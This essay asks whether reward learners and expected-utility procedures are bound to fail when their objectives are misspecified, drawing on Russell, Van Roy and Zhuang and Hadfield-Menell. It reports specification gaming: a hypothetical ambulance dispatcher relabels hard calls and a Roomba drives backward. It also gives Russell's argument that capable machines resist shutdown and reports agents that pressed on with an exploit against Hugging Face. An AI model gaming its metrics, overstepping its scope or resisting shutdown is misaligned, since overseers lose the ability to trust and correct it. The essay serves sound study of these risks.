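# Whether misspecified values are a structural failure of reward-learning agents and formal decision procedures

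## Reward learners, formal decision procedures and how a value specification fails

Reinforcement learning and decision theory both describe choice as maximizing a number. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards and changes its behaviour to collect more. In decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent assigns a numerical utility to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility. In both cases someone has to supply the numbers. If the numbers are wrong, a system may score very well on a measure while producing results that the people who chose that measure consider bad.

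Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that before people give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they should make sure it is the purpose they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later gave the name "standard model" to building machines around an objective that people fix in advance. Researchers still dispute whether the failures of such machines come from the design itself or from mistakes that a more careful designer could avoid.

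The true objective is what the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy objective is the reward or utility function that the system receives or learns in its place. A specification failure is a result that is good by the proxy objective but bad by the true objective because the two differ. A chess program that loses because it searches too few moves has failed in a different way, since the loss is bad by both objectives. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* likewise separates the problem of defining the behaviour people want from the problem of computing it, and sets the second aside, since even a system with infinite computing power would need the definition.

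### Learning from reward

A reward-learning agent adjusts its behaviour in response to a reward, a numerical score for its actions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of each available action in every state.

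What counts is reward over time, and the name for that total is the return. Most work uses a discounted return, in which later rewards weigh less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. Because the environment may be random, the agent aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) states the goal of the field as choosing a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, under the heading "Maximum expected utility principle", a term from decision theory.

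Q-learning is one of the simpler ways to pursue that goal. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the cumulative reward that follows each action in each state, and corrects the estimate as experience comes in. For a task that ends after a single action the correction is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the reward just received and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If Q stands at 0.5, the reward is 1 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.55. (In longer tasks the discounted value of the best next action joins r inside the bracket.) As *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) explains, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but with a small probability ε it picks at random, so that it also tries actions that look worse. The reward enters all this as a bare number. The update would run in exactly the same way if the number measured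 something nobody cared about.

### Choosing by expected utility

A formal decision procedure is a rule that takes options, probabilities and values as inputs and returns a choice. The best known is to maximize expected utility. For an option A with possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. A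 designer can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still get the wrong choice, because the choice also depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities.

Where should such numbers come from? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences can supply them, if the preferences cover lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) and satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
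- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) illustrate the independence axiom with someone who prefers an apple to a banana. That person should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the agent does. Critics reject some of the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024),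 for example, objects that they do not allow for goals that cannot be compared.

The utility function in the theorem is unique only up to a positive linear rescaling, so multiplying it by a positive constant and adding any constant gives a function that represents the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a three-in-four chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, ¾ for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff fit these preferences. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives utilities of 1, 4 and 5, which fit equally well, so the traveller's choices cannot distinguish the two scales.

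This clause also determines when a utility function is wrong. If the proxy objective is a positive linear rescaling of the true one, both rank all lotteries in the same order. Any other difference between them can reverse the ranking of some pair of lotteries.

The theorem shows how to represent preferences as numbers, but it doesn't establish whether those preferences are good. It also doesn't guarantee that a utility function a programmer writes directly is a good one. Such a function represents some coherent set of preferences, but they may not be the programmer's or anyone else's.

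### Return as a utility over histories

The two kinds of system are closer than their separate literatures suggest. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe an agent's whole career as a history, a sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… of actions and percepts, where each percept contains an observation and a reward. A utility function over histories gives every such sequence a number. The discounted return does precisely that:

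u(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = Σ γᵗrₜ

An agent that maximizes expected return maximizes the expectation of a utility function that depends only on the rewards in its history. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, treat reward learning as the special case in which the utility of each moment equals the last reward received. More general utility functions can depend on what the agent did or saw. That matters for reward tampering, where a system changes the process that produces its reward. But someone still has to specify the utility function, as *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concedes.

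A utility function over histories can also be converted into a reward. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. This reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start. For it to depend only on the latest step, as in most practical reinforcement learning, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom about how value accumulates over time.

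Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that rewards the agent for doing what that policy prescribes. In this sense, both a thermostat and a brick maximize utility. Knowing that a system maximizes a utility function is therefore not enough to predict that it will fail. To argue that it will, one must also show where the function came from or what else the system can do.

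A second limit on the link is that the formula describes how training judges a policy but leaves open what the trained agent pursues, if anything. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* places the utility function outside both the agent and its environment. The function defines the designer's problem, and a successful agent may or may not contain a representation of it. Everitt and Hutter also caution that neural networks learn less perfectly than the idealized Bayesian agents in their theorems. A result about an ideal maximizer of return is evidence about a real network only to the extent that the network behaves like one.

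### One dispatcher, two systems

A hypothetical ambulance service wants to do as much good as it can for its patients. That good is hard to measure from the records, so the service scores its dispatcher, a computer program, on the share of urgent calls that an ambulance reaches within eight minutes. The program can dispatch honestly or relabel the hard calls as non-urgent to raise its score.

| Option | Score (proxy objective) | Units of good (true objective) |
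|---|---|---|
| Honest dispatch | 0.80 | 10 |
| Relabel hard calls | 0.95 | 4 |

Honest dispatch reaches 80 of 100 urgent calls in time, for a score of 0.80. Removing 16 of the missed calls from the urgent list raises the score to 80 out of 84, or about 0.95, without any ambulance going faster. Those 16 patients now wait behind everyone still on the list.

Suppose first that the program maximizes expected utility, and that its utility function is the service's own measure, which assigns 1 to a listed urgent call reached in time and 0 to a listed call missed. Honest dispatch has an expected utility of 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80, and relabelling has 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so the program relabels. By the uniqueness clause, turning the score into a percentage or adding 50 to it would change nothing. A utility function that tracks good would change the program's choice, but no positive rescaling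 of the score can produce one, because the score ranks these two options in the opposite order. Turning 0.80 into 10 and 0.95 into 4 requires multiplying by −40 and adding 42.

Suppose the program is a Q-learner. It chooses one option per shift, receives the shift's score as its reward and updates by Q ← Q + α(r − Q), with α = 0.1. Both estimates start at 0, and the first shift happens to be honest, which raises the estimate for honest dispatch to 0.08. From then on honest dispatch has the higher estimate, which climbs towards 0.80, and for a long time the program causes the service no problems.

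But the learner explores. If it picks at random in one shift out of ten, it relabels in about one shift out of twenty. The first such shift raises the estimate for relabelling from 0 to 0.095, the second raises it to about 0.18, and the eighteenth, which comes after about 360 shifts on average, raises it above 0.80. From then on, the learner relabels in nineteen shifts out of twenty. The average score rises from about 0.81 to 0.94, while the average good done per shift drops from 9.7 units to 4.3.

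Both systems fail because neither calculation uses the last column of the table. Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming, which means meeting the stated criterion in a way its author did not intend. The expected-utility calculation chooses relabelling immediately, provided somebody has listed it among the options. The Q-learner has to find it by chance while exploring. Without exploration, this learner would never have left honest dispatch, even under the same faulty score.

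The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Everitt and Hutter cite it in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Response times were evidence of how patients fared while the program dispatched honestly, but much weaker evidence once it could raise the score by editing the list. The law is better read as a warning than as a universal claim, since some measures remain good after becoming targets. The warning is that a correlation seen under ordinary behaviour may not hold when behaviour is selected to raise the measure.

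### Four things "structural" can mean

Suppose the service discovers the trick and locks the labels. If the program goes back to dispatching properly, the failure was incidental, because it came from a particular mistake that the service could fix while keeping the design. But if the program starts sending the nearest vehicle to every call, with or without a paramedic on board, because any arrival stops the clock, then fixing the first mistake has only exposed another. A failure is structural when it follows from the form of the design in this way, so that no single repair removes it.

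Writers who call misspecification structural have at least four different claims in mind:

1. Every such system fails.
2. Every such system fails in some environment.
3. Failure grows with capability.
4. Systems built by present methods usually fail.

A chess program seems to be a counterexample to the claim that every such system fails. Van Roy notes that a designer can write down a chess player's objective exactly: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every other position. As long as the program cannot tamper with the scoring, there is no gap between proxy and true objective for it to exploit. Defenders of the universal claim therefore have to restrict it, for instance to systems that act in the open world on objectives as rich as human welfare. Van Roy also thinks that an accurate reward function is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write for complex domains.

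The claim that every such system fails in *some* environment is much weaker, and an example from Van Roy shows how it can hold when the error is small. An agent moves among three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount M. Leaving the common state takes a long time because each attempt has a small probability of success. The designer makes one mistake, giving the stepping stone a reward of M/20 on the reasonable assumption that being there is a good sign.

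If M is 1,000 and the chance of leaving the common state is one in a hundred per step, a full circuit through the goal takes 102 steps on average and earns about 10 per step by the faulty reward. Standing still on the stepping stone earns 50 per step, so an agent that maximizes the faulty reward stands still and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. If the chance of leaving is one in two, the circuit takes four steps on average and earns about 262 per step, so the same error does no harm. Van Roy reports a general theorem that if the degree of this error stays above any fixed minimum, however small, a large enough M and a low enough chance of leaving will produce the worst result.

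Van Roy describes a similar failure in practice. Researchers trained an agent on human choices between clips of play from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stalled at the top. Van Roy attributes this to the same confusion of means with ends. Still, a proof that a bad environment exists does not establish that anyone will deploy the system there.

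The claim that failure grows with capability is about optimization pressure, or how far a system searches for options that score higher on its proxy objective. The dispatcher example fits this claim, since the learner that never explored never relabelled. But a more capable dispatcher might also find faster routes, which would both raise the score and help patients. For the claim to hold, the search must eventually exhaust such gains and turn to options that raise the score without doing good. Whether and when that happens depends on the available options, and a system could be harmless today even if the claim is true.

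Whether systems built by present methods *usually* fail depends on how often they fail with the rewards people actually write or learn and the training they actually run. The three-state example is very little evidence that they usually fail, though chess is not evidence against it. Van Roy judges that reward functions learned from human choices often do better than hand-written ones but remain prone to the same exploitation. He doesn't give a rate, so his assessment doesn't establish that such systems usually fail.

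## The view that any system pursuing a fixed objective will fail

In the standard model, people fix a machine's objective in advance. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the same approach in several fields outside artificial intelligence. Control theorists minimize a cost function, for instance one that rises as an aircraft strays from its course. Operations researchers maximize a reward, statisticians minimize an expected loss, and economists maximize the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. Within AI, the model covers both reinforcement learners and route planners, which receive a destination and a cost for each step. On this account, reward-learning agents and formal decision procedures both follow the standard model.

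Russell's premise is that people can seldom state their objective completely and correctly. He defines what they want as a ranking of lotteries over complete futures, which is far more than anybody could write down or even think through. This doesn't matter in Go or chess. But when a system recommends medical treatments, the relevant preferences belong to patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers, and nobody knows them all at the start of a case. The system will have to work from a partial statement of them. If it treats that statement as final, whatever people turn out to want, it has a fixed objective.

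Russell thinks that a highly competent machine, combined with people who specify their preferences imperfectly, is enough for catastrophe, and that the standard model makes this outcome "almost inevitable". He means capable machines that act in the real world, so his claim is narrower than the view that any system pursuing a fixed objective will fail.

### What happens to the variables nobody mentioned

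According to this view, a fixed objective leads to failure because of what it omits. Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge, that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

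Variables left out of an objective still compete with those in it for money, time, space and attention, so an optimizer can have a reason to change them. Suppose the ambulance service has locked its labels and put the dispatcher in charge of the crews' shifts. Rest is not part of the score. Each hour of rest the program cancels keeps an ambulance on the road for another hour and raises the score a little, so the score is highest when crews get no rest. A paramedic would say that losing the last hour of rest matters much more than losing the first, but the calculation treats them alike.

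Russell is right to write "often," because a variable left out of the objective is safe to the extent that it contributes to one that is included. If tired crews drive more slowly, for example, the program will leave them some rest, but only as much as response times require.

*What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a Quanta Magazine column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba began driving backward. Mitchell herself rejects Russell's conclusion. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, Russell applies similar reasoning to chatbots. He argues that because developers train them to please users, they give the answers people expect, even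 false ones.

The owner of a Roomba can change a faulty reward the same evening, but Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the chance to correct such mistakes disappears as machines become more capable. A machine that has been switched off can't achieve its objective, so preventing the switch-off is a useful step towards almost any objective, and a sufficiently intelligent machine will have planned for it. The machine doesn't need a survival instinct, but it must be able to plan, represent its own shutdown as an obstacle and have some means of preventing it. A Q-learner choosing between two kinds of shift meets none of these conditions, so this part of the argument applies much more to future systems than to simple present ones.

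### Giving the machine a moral theory

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use a thought experiment to test whether a designer could avoid this failure by writing down what is actually good, rather than a lazy objective like response times. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years and enforce, throughout the universe and for all time, whatever consistent moral principles you give it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told. The genie is dangerous because its "superpower" lets it reach its goals by methods nobody expects, and its "literalness" means that it recognizes only precise specifications and has no common sense to interpret anything vaguer. They argue that a machine with enough optimizing ability would resemble it in both respects.

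Suppose the theory is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that pleasure is the good. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine told to maximize human pleasure could therefore rebuild people's brains so that the gloss attaches, at full strength, to lying motionless on the ground. Most people recoil from this world, although it contains about as much pleasure as possible. The case shows that people value things other than pleasure, so a respected moral theory can omit something they value, just as the dispatcher's score does.

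An objective can refer to everything people care about and still fail if the system can change what the objective refers to. Desire satisfaction, which tells the machine to give people whatever they want, has this problem because wants reside in brains and the machine can alter brains. One person's preferences are often inconsistent, and different people's preferences conflict, so the machine could probably score higher by rewiring everyone to want to lie quietly on the ground than by building a world that caters to the wants they have now. In the ambulance example, relabelling hard calls as non-urgent works in the same way.

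They support these cases with psychology. In one experiment, researchers asked men to point to the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and those who missed the switch readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. If people misreport a preference seconds after acting on it, a designer can't learn their utility function simply by asking them.

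Muehlhauser and Helm admit that all this falls short of a proof. They call their cases "intuition pumps" and list a dozen or so moral theories that they don't examine, from rule utilitarianism to virtue ethics. They favour a family of theories that defines the good by what people would want if they knew more and had reflected on their values. They conclude that nobody has yet produced a theory fit to give such a machine, which is a weaker claim than that nobody can. This conclusion depends heavily on the machine's superpower, since a program with the same instruction but no way to alter brains would do far less damage. Their argument is about utility functions over states of the world, and they set reward learners aside in a footnote because an agent that pursues only reward might seize control of its own reward signal. Russell extends the charge to both kinds of system.

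### A model in which the loss has no floor

Thought experiments don't establish how much harm results from leaving something out of an objective, or under what conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, answer both questions for a mathematical model. A state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, and a human's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes compete, as if for a shared budget, because a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute. The human gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot changes the world gradually, and in the long run it brings the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value.

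Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows that what Russell says happens "often" always happens in this model. If the process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. They add that this outcome may be harmless, because the lowest possible value of an attribute can be quite tolerable.

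A two-attribute example shows when it isn't. Let the human's utility be

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y)

and let x and y share a budget of 2. A robot that wastes nothing stays on the line x + y = 2. The human measures only x, so the robot raises x, and y falls to pay for it.

| x (measured) | y (unmeasured) | U (true objective) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.74 |
| 3 | −1 | −2.8 |
| 5 | −3 | −20.1 |

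From x = 0 to x = 1, the robot does what its owner hoped, and an owner who judged it on that stretch would be pleased. After that, each step worsens the second term of U more than it improves the first. Between x = 3 and x = 5, the first term improves by about 0.04 and the second worsens by about 17.4.

The budget limits the sum of x and y, so y can fall indefinitely as long as x rises to match. Each further unit that y falls multiplies the harm from y by e, about 2.7, and the first term cannot make up for this because it never rises above zero. Utility therefore eventually falls below any given level and stays there.

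Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which this happens. First, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. In the example, a state has a utility of at least −20 only if x and y are both above about −3. Since they add up to at most 2, neither can then exceed about 5. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than −20. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. If y could not go below 0, the robot would stop at x = 2 with a utility of −1.14, which is worse than the best state but not disastrous.

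Compactness is also necessary for the guarantee. Without it, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can maximize while utility keeps returning to a tolerable level. For instance, if U were x + y, the human would accept trading one attribute for the other at a constant rate, and U would stay at 2 however much the robot increased the proxy.

The conditions depend mainly on diminishing returns, which are common. A tenth hour of rest, for example, is worth less than the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of budget. They show that the set is compact if three things hold: each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and tends to zero, utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and each attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of budget per unit. The example qualifies, since the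 sensitivity of x is e^(−x). The lower bound is harder to meet literally. Hours of rest and most other quantities can't go below zero, so a real loss will usually have a limit. For attributes such as clean air, people could not live with a loss that reached this limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a recommender system, a program that ranks posts for users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they measure only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A proxy that adds the two measured attributes is highest when each is about 7.1 and the others are 0, which gives a utility of about 14.1. In this example, optimizing the proxy first raises utility and then lowers it, but utility cannot fall indefinitely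 because the constraint on the squares limits how low any attribute can go.

The theorem holds for any algorithm the robot uses and any attributes the human chooses to measure. It doesn't cover an objective that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly, or a robot that stops early. Further theorems on misspecified objectives appeared in 2022 and in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

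The most useful result for Russell's view comes from changing the model so that the human can replace the proxy at regular intervals, although each new proxy is still incomplete. If the human always picks the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, and the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough, every step raises true utility until the leading sensitivities are equal. In the two-attribute example, the human asks for x when x = 0, because the sensitivity of x is then 1 and that of y is about 0.14. The human stops the robot at x = 1, the best feasible point, whereas pursuing the same incomplete objective permanently would be ruinous.

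This too depends on certain conditions. A wasteful robot could give up a very large amount of y for a tiny amount of x, and with the worst such robot, the human's only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The human must also know which attributes matter most as circumstances change, and must keep the power to replace the objective. Russell expects a capable machine to resist letting anyone else have that power.

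### The objection that an intelligent system would know what people meant

The roboticist Rodney Brooks holds that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would understand the problems it was causing. A month after Russell answered him in print, Mitchell (2019) raised a related objection in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. She criticizes Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell finds it incoherent to suppose that a machine could surpass people in general wisdom and social skill yet lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted that.

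Russell replies to Brooks that the machine may well be aware of the harm, but that awareness would not stop it. If the best plan for the stated goal causes problems for people, the goal must have left out something that people value, and the machine has no reason to count those problems against the plan. In the expected-utility formula, a better understanding of people improves the probabilities, P(o given A), because the machine can predict more accurately what they will feel and do, but it does not change the utilities, U(o). For example, a climate controller that fully understood how horrified people were would be better at anticipating their resistance.

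This reply rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

The reply defeats the objection that understanding is enough. Mitchell also has a deeper objection, that goals and intelligence can't be separated in this way. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives along with its other abilities by living in human society, and nobody could simply insert them. Common sense and values would then temper whatever it pursued. She admits that she can't prove this. In Quanta Magazine, she adds that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence that has no goals until someone supplies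 them.

Mitchell's evidence comes from humans, who are only one product of evolution and may be a poor guide to machines. Even among humans, the evidence is weaker than her argument requires, because many people understand what others want from them and do something else. If Mitchell is right, the fixed-objective machine in Russell's argument can't be highly intelligent, but the values a machine acquired for itself might still be bad.

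Recent systems offer a little evidence on the narrower point. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* quotes the reasoning log of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. In one entry, the agents describe an exploit as "outside intended scope", say that the task is impossible and that peers are doing the same, and conclude that they should continue. A single log entry can't establish what caused the behaviour, and these agents may not pursue a fixed objective in Russell's sense, but they did go ahead after stating that the exploit was outside what people intended, which the objection treats as implausible.

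### What the view does not claim

Russell considers a fixed objective suitable when people can completely specify the objectives relevant to a machine's scope of action. He therefore treats the standard model as an extreme special case of a better one. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports, in Ukrainian, an October 2026 interview in which he gives the example of a laboratory robot that can only drive to the lift, greet a visitor and bring the visitor back. People can foresee most of what such a robot might do, so a simple command is good enough. Problems begin when a machine's possible actions go beyond what people can foresee.

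Russell also does not object to choosing by formal calculation. His proposed replacement, a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences and learns them from behaviour, still maximizes the satisfaction of those preferences. In *Human-Compatible AI*, the editor Nathan Gardels reports suggesting to Russell that human values are too varied for a machine to serve. Russell replied that an AI maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect exactly that variety. He used "utility" in the economist's sense, as a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He objects instead to putting values into a machine, which he calls a mistake because people are so likely to get them wrong.

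Russell himself points out that uncertainty alone does not make an objective less fixed. If a system gives equal odds to two utility functions and can never learn which is right, it will rank its options by the average of the two, as if a designer had made that average its objective. Its behaviour can differ only if it can still receive evidence about what people want and change what it does in response.

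## The view that the objective is at fault and the procedure is not

Russell objects to fixing a machine's objective in advance, but he keeps maximization as the procedure. One can defend that procedure more fully than he does by arguing that if a system maximizes the wrong objective, someone gave it the wrong objective, and the remedy is to find a better one. Specification failures are then incidental to the procedure, however often they happen. Decision theory and reinforcement learning each provide an argument for this view.

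### Utility as a record of the agent's own preferences

Decision theorists have traditionally judged only whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other, not whether its ends are good. This attitude predates decision theory. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume held that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

Early writers on gambling were less neutral. According to *Rationality in Economics*, most apparently considered only maximizing expected wealth, until Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 proposed maximizing expected utility. Economists later gave up on objective measures of utility, because none could explain how consumers respond to changes in prices and wealth. They assumed instead that each consumer maximizes a subjective, unobservable utility function. If utility records a person's own preferences,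 the theory can't give that person the wrong objective, as a theory that told everyone to maximize wealth could do to a monk.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern made the idea exact for gambles with known probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to cases where the probabilities aren't given. If an agent's preferences among acts obey his axioms, those preferences determine how likely the agent thinks each event is and how much it values each outcome.

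The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws out what follows. An act's utility measures how strongly the agent desires to perform it, so the instruction to maximize expected utility comes down to doing what one most wants to do. On von Neumann's construction, an agent that always chooses an option it most prefers maximizes expected utility automatically, because its preferences are where the utilities came from. (The book calls the first of these claims "seemingly innocuous" and later challenges it.)

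An agent of this kind can't have the wrong utility function by its own standards. It can hold false beliefs, miscalculate or change its mind. Its preferences can also violate the axioms, in which case no utility function represents them. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky describe transitivity as a typical requirement that most but not all normative models impose. Requirements like this concern only whether preferences are consistent with one another, so a dispatcher that truly preferred short response times to keeping patients alive could satisfy all of them.

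The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that we cannot judge even the consistency of choices without looking outside them, to the chooser's aims, values or norms. Suppose a guest declines the last apple in a bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. A standard test counts these choices as inconsistent, because the presence of a second apple reversed the guest's preference between an apple and nothing. The choices make sense once we know that the guest thinks it rude to take the last apple.

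A defender of the theory can describe the options in more detail, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" become different outcomes. That restores consistency, but only somebody who already knows about the norm would think to draw this distinction. This is a problem for a programmer who tries to copy the guest's preferences into a machine by watching what the guest eats, though not for the guest.

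### Writing the function for a delegate

Bowling and colleagues distinguish between "subjective goals", where the maximizing agent also holds the preferences, and "objective goals", where a designer holds them and a separate agent pursues them. The monk's goals are subjective, while those of an ambulance service that buys a dispatching program are objective. The service can convey what it wants by demonstrating good dispatching, by ranking examples of behaviour, or by correcting the program as it works, but any of these methods can leave out part of what it wants.

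When the dispatcher relabels hard calls, its choices are coherent and fit its utility function, but that function is wrong for the service. On this view, the failure is an error in transcribing the service's goals into the function, and the procedure that acted on it is no more at fault than a calculator when someone mistypes a figure.

Decision analysts have a method for avoiding such errors. They assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, then ask the client to compare any outcome in between with a gamble on those two. They vary the chance of the best outcome until the client is indifferent, and that chance is the utility of the outcome in between. This is how a three-in-four chance of Cardiff gave Bangkok a utility of 0.75. But the method works only if the client has a settled preference that does not depend on how the analyst asks.

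In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested whether people's preferences between bets depend on how they are asked. They gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, an average payoff of $3.95. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, an average payoff of $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the riskier one.

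Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that the reversals occur because people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people who choose between bets give the odds more weight. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the reversals would disappear under proper incentives, but they found that the reversals persisted when they repeated the experiment with real money in 1979.

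An analyst building a utility function for one of these students would rank the safer bet higher if the function were based on the student's choices, and lower if it were based on the student's prices. No single function fits both, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. A program that acted for the student would have to follow one set of answers and override the other.

Still, the experiment used bets whose average payoffs differ by a cent, and people who waver between such close options can have firm preferences between distant ones. Nobody in the study would have traded a 99% chance of $16 for a 99% chance of $4. Likewise, the ambulance service knows without an analyst's help that it prefers treated patients to relabelled ones. Careful elicitation could remove errors that large.

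It is much less clear that elicitation could supply a whole utility function. A dispatcher has to weigh minutes of delay for one patient against the risk of delay for another, and the service's staff will never have considered many of these trade-offs. If their answers depend on how the question is worded, there may be no earlier preference to copy, and it then makes no sense to call the program's number a transcription error. Decision theory's neutrality is a drawback here because it leaves the choice of ends to the agent, and the service hasn't decided what its ends are.

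### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed what he called the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, the hypothesis originally helped organize thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had before it. Murphy notes that its truth depends on what one means by goals and purposes, and researchers have since worked out which goals a reward can express.

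Bowling and colleagues explain why the thesis matters so much to the field. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right and every goal amounts to maximizing reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

If the hypothesis is true, some reward captures exactly what the ambulance service wants, and when the dispatcher games its score, the service has used a different one. This is about the strongest form of the view, since it attributes every specification failure to the reward. But the hypothesis is only that the right reward exists, so believing it would not help the service find that reward.

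Like decision theorists, Sutton is neutral about ends. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he calls the reward function "arbitrary". For a chess player the reward is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is to gain pleasure and avoid pain. He would add a reward for coming to understand one's surroundings. Unlike a squirrel, however, a machine may act on people's behalf, so its reward can be wrong for them.

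### Silver and Sutton's two levels

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a way to find a suitable reward while the agent is already at work. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions instead of from human examples. They therefore reject rewards that depend on "human prejudgement", such as an expert's rating of a health plan that nobody has yet followed. An agent that learns from such ratings can't discover a plan that the expert undervalues.

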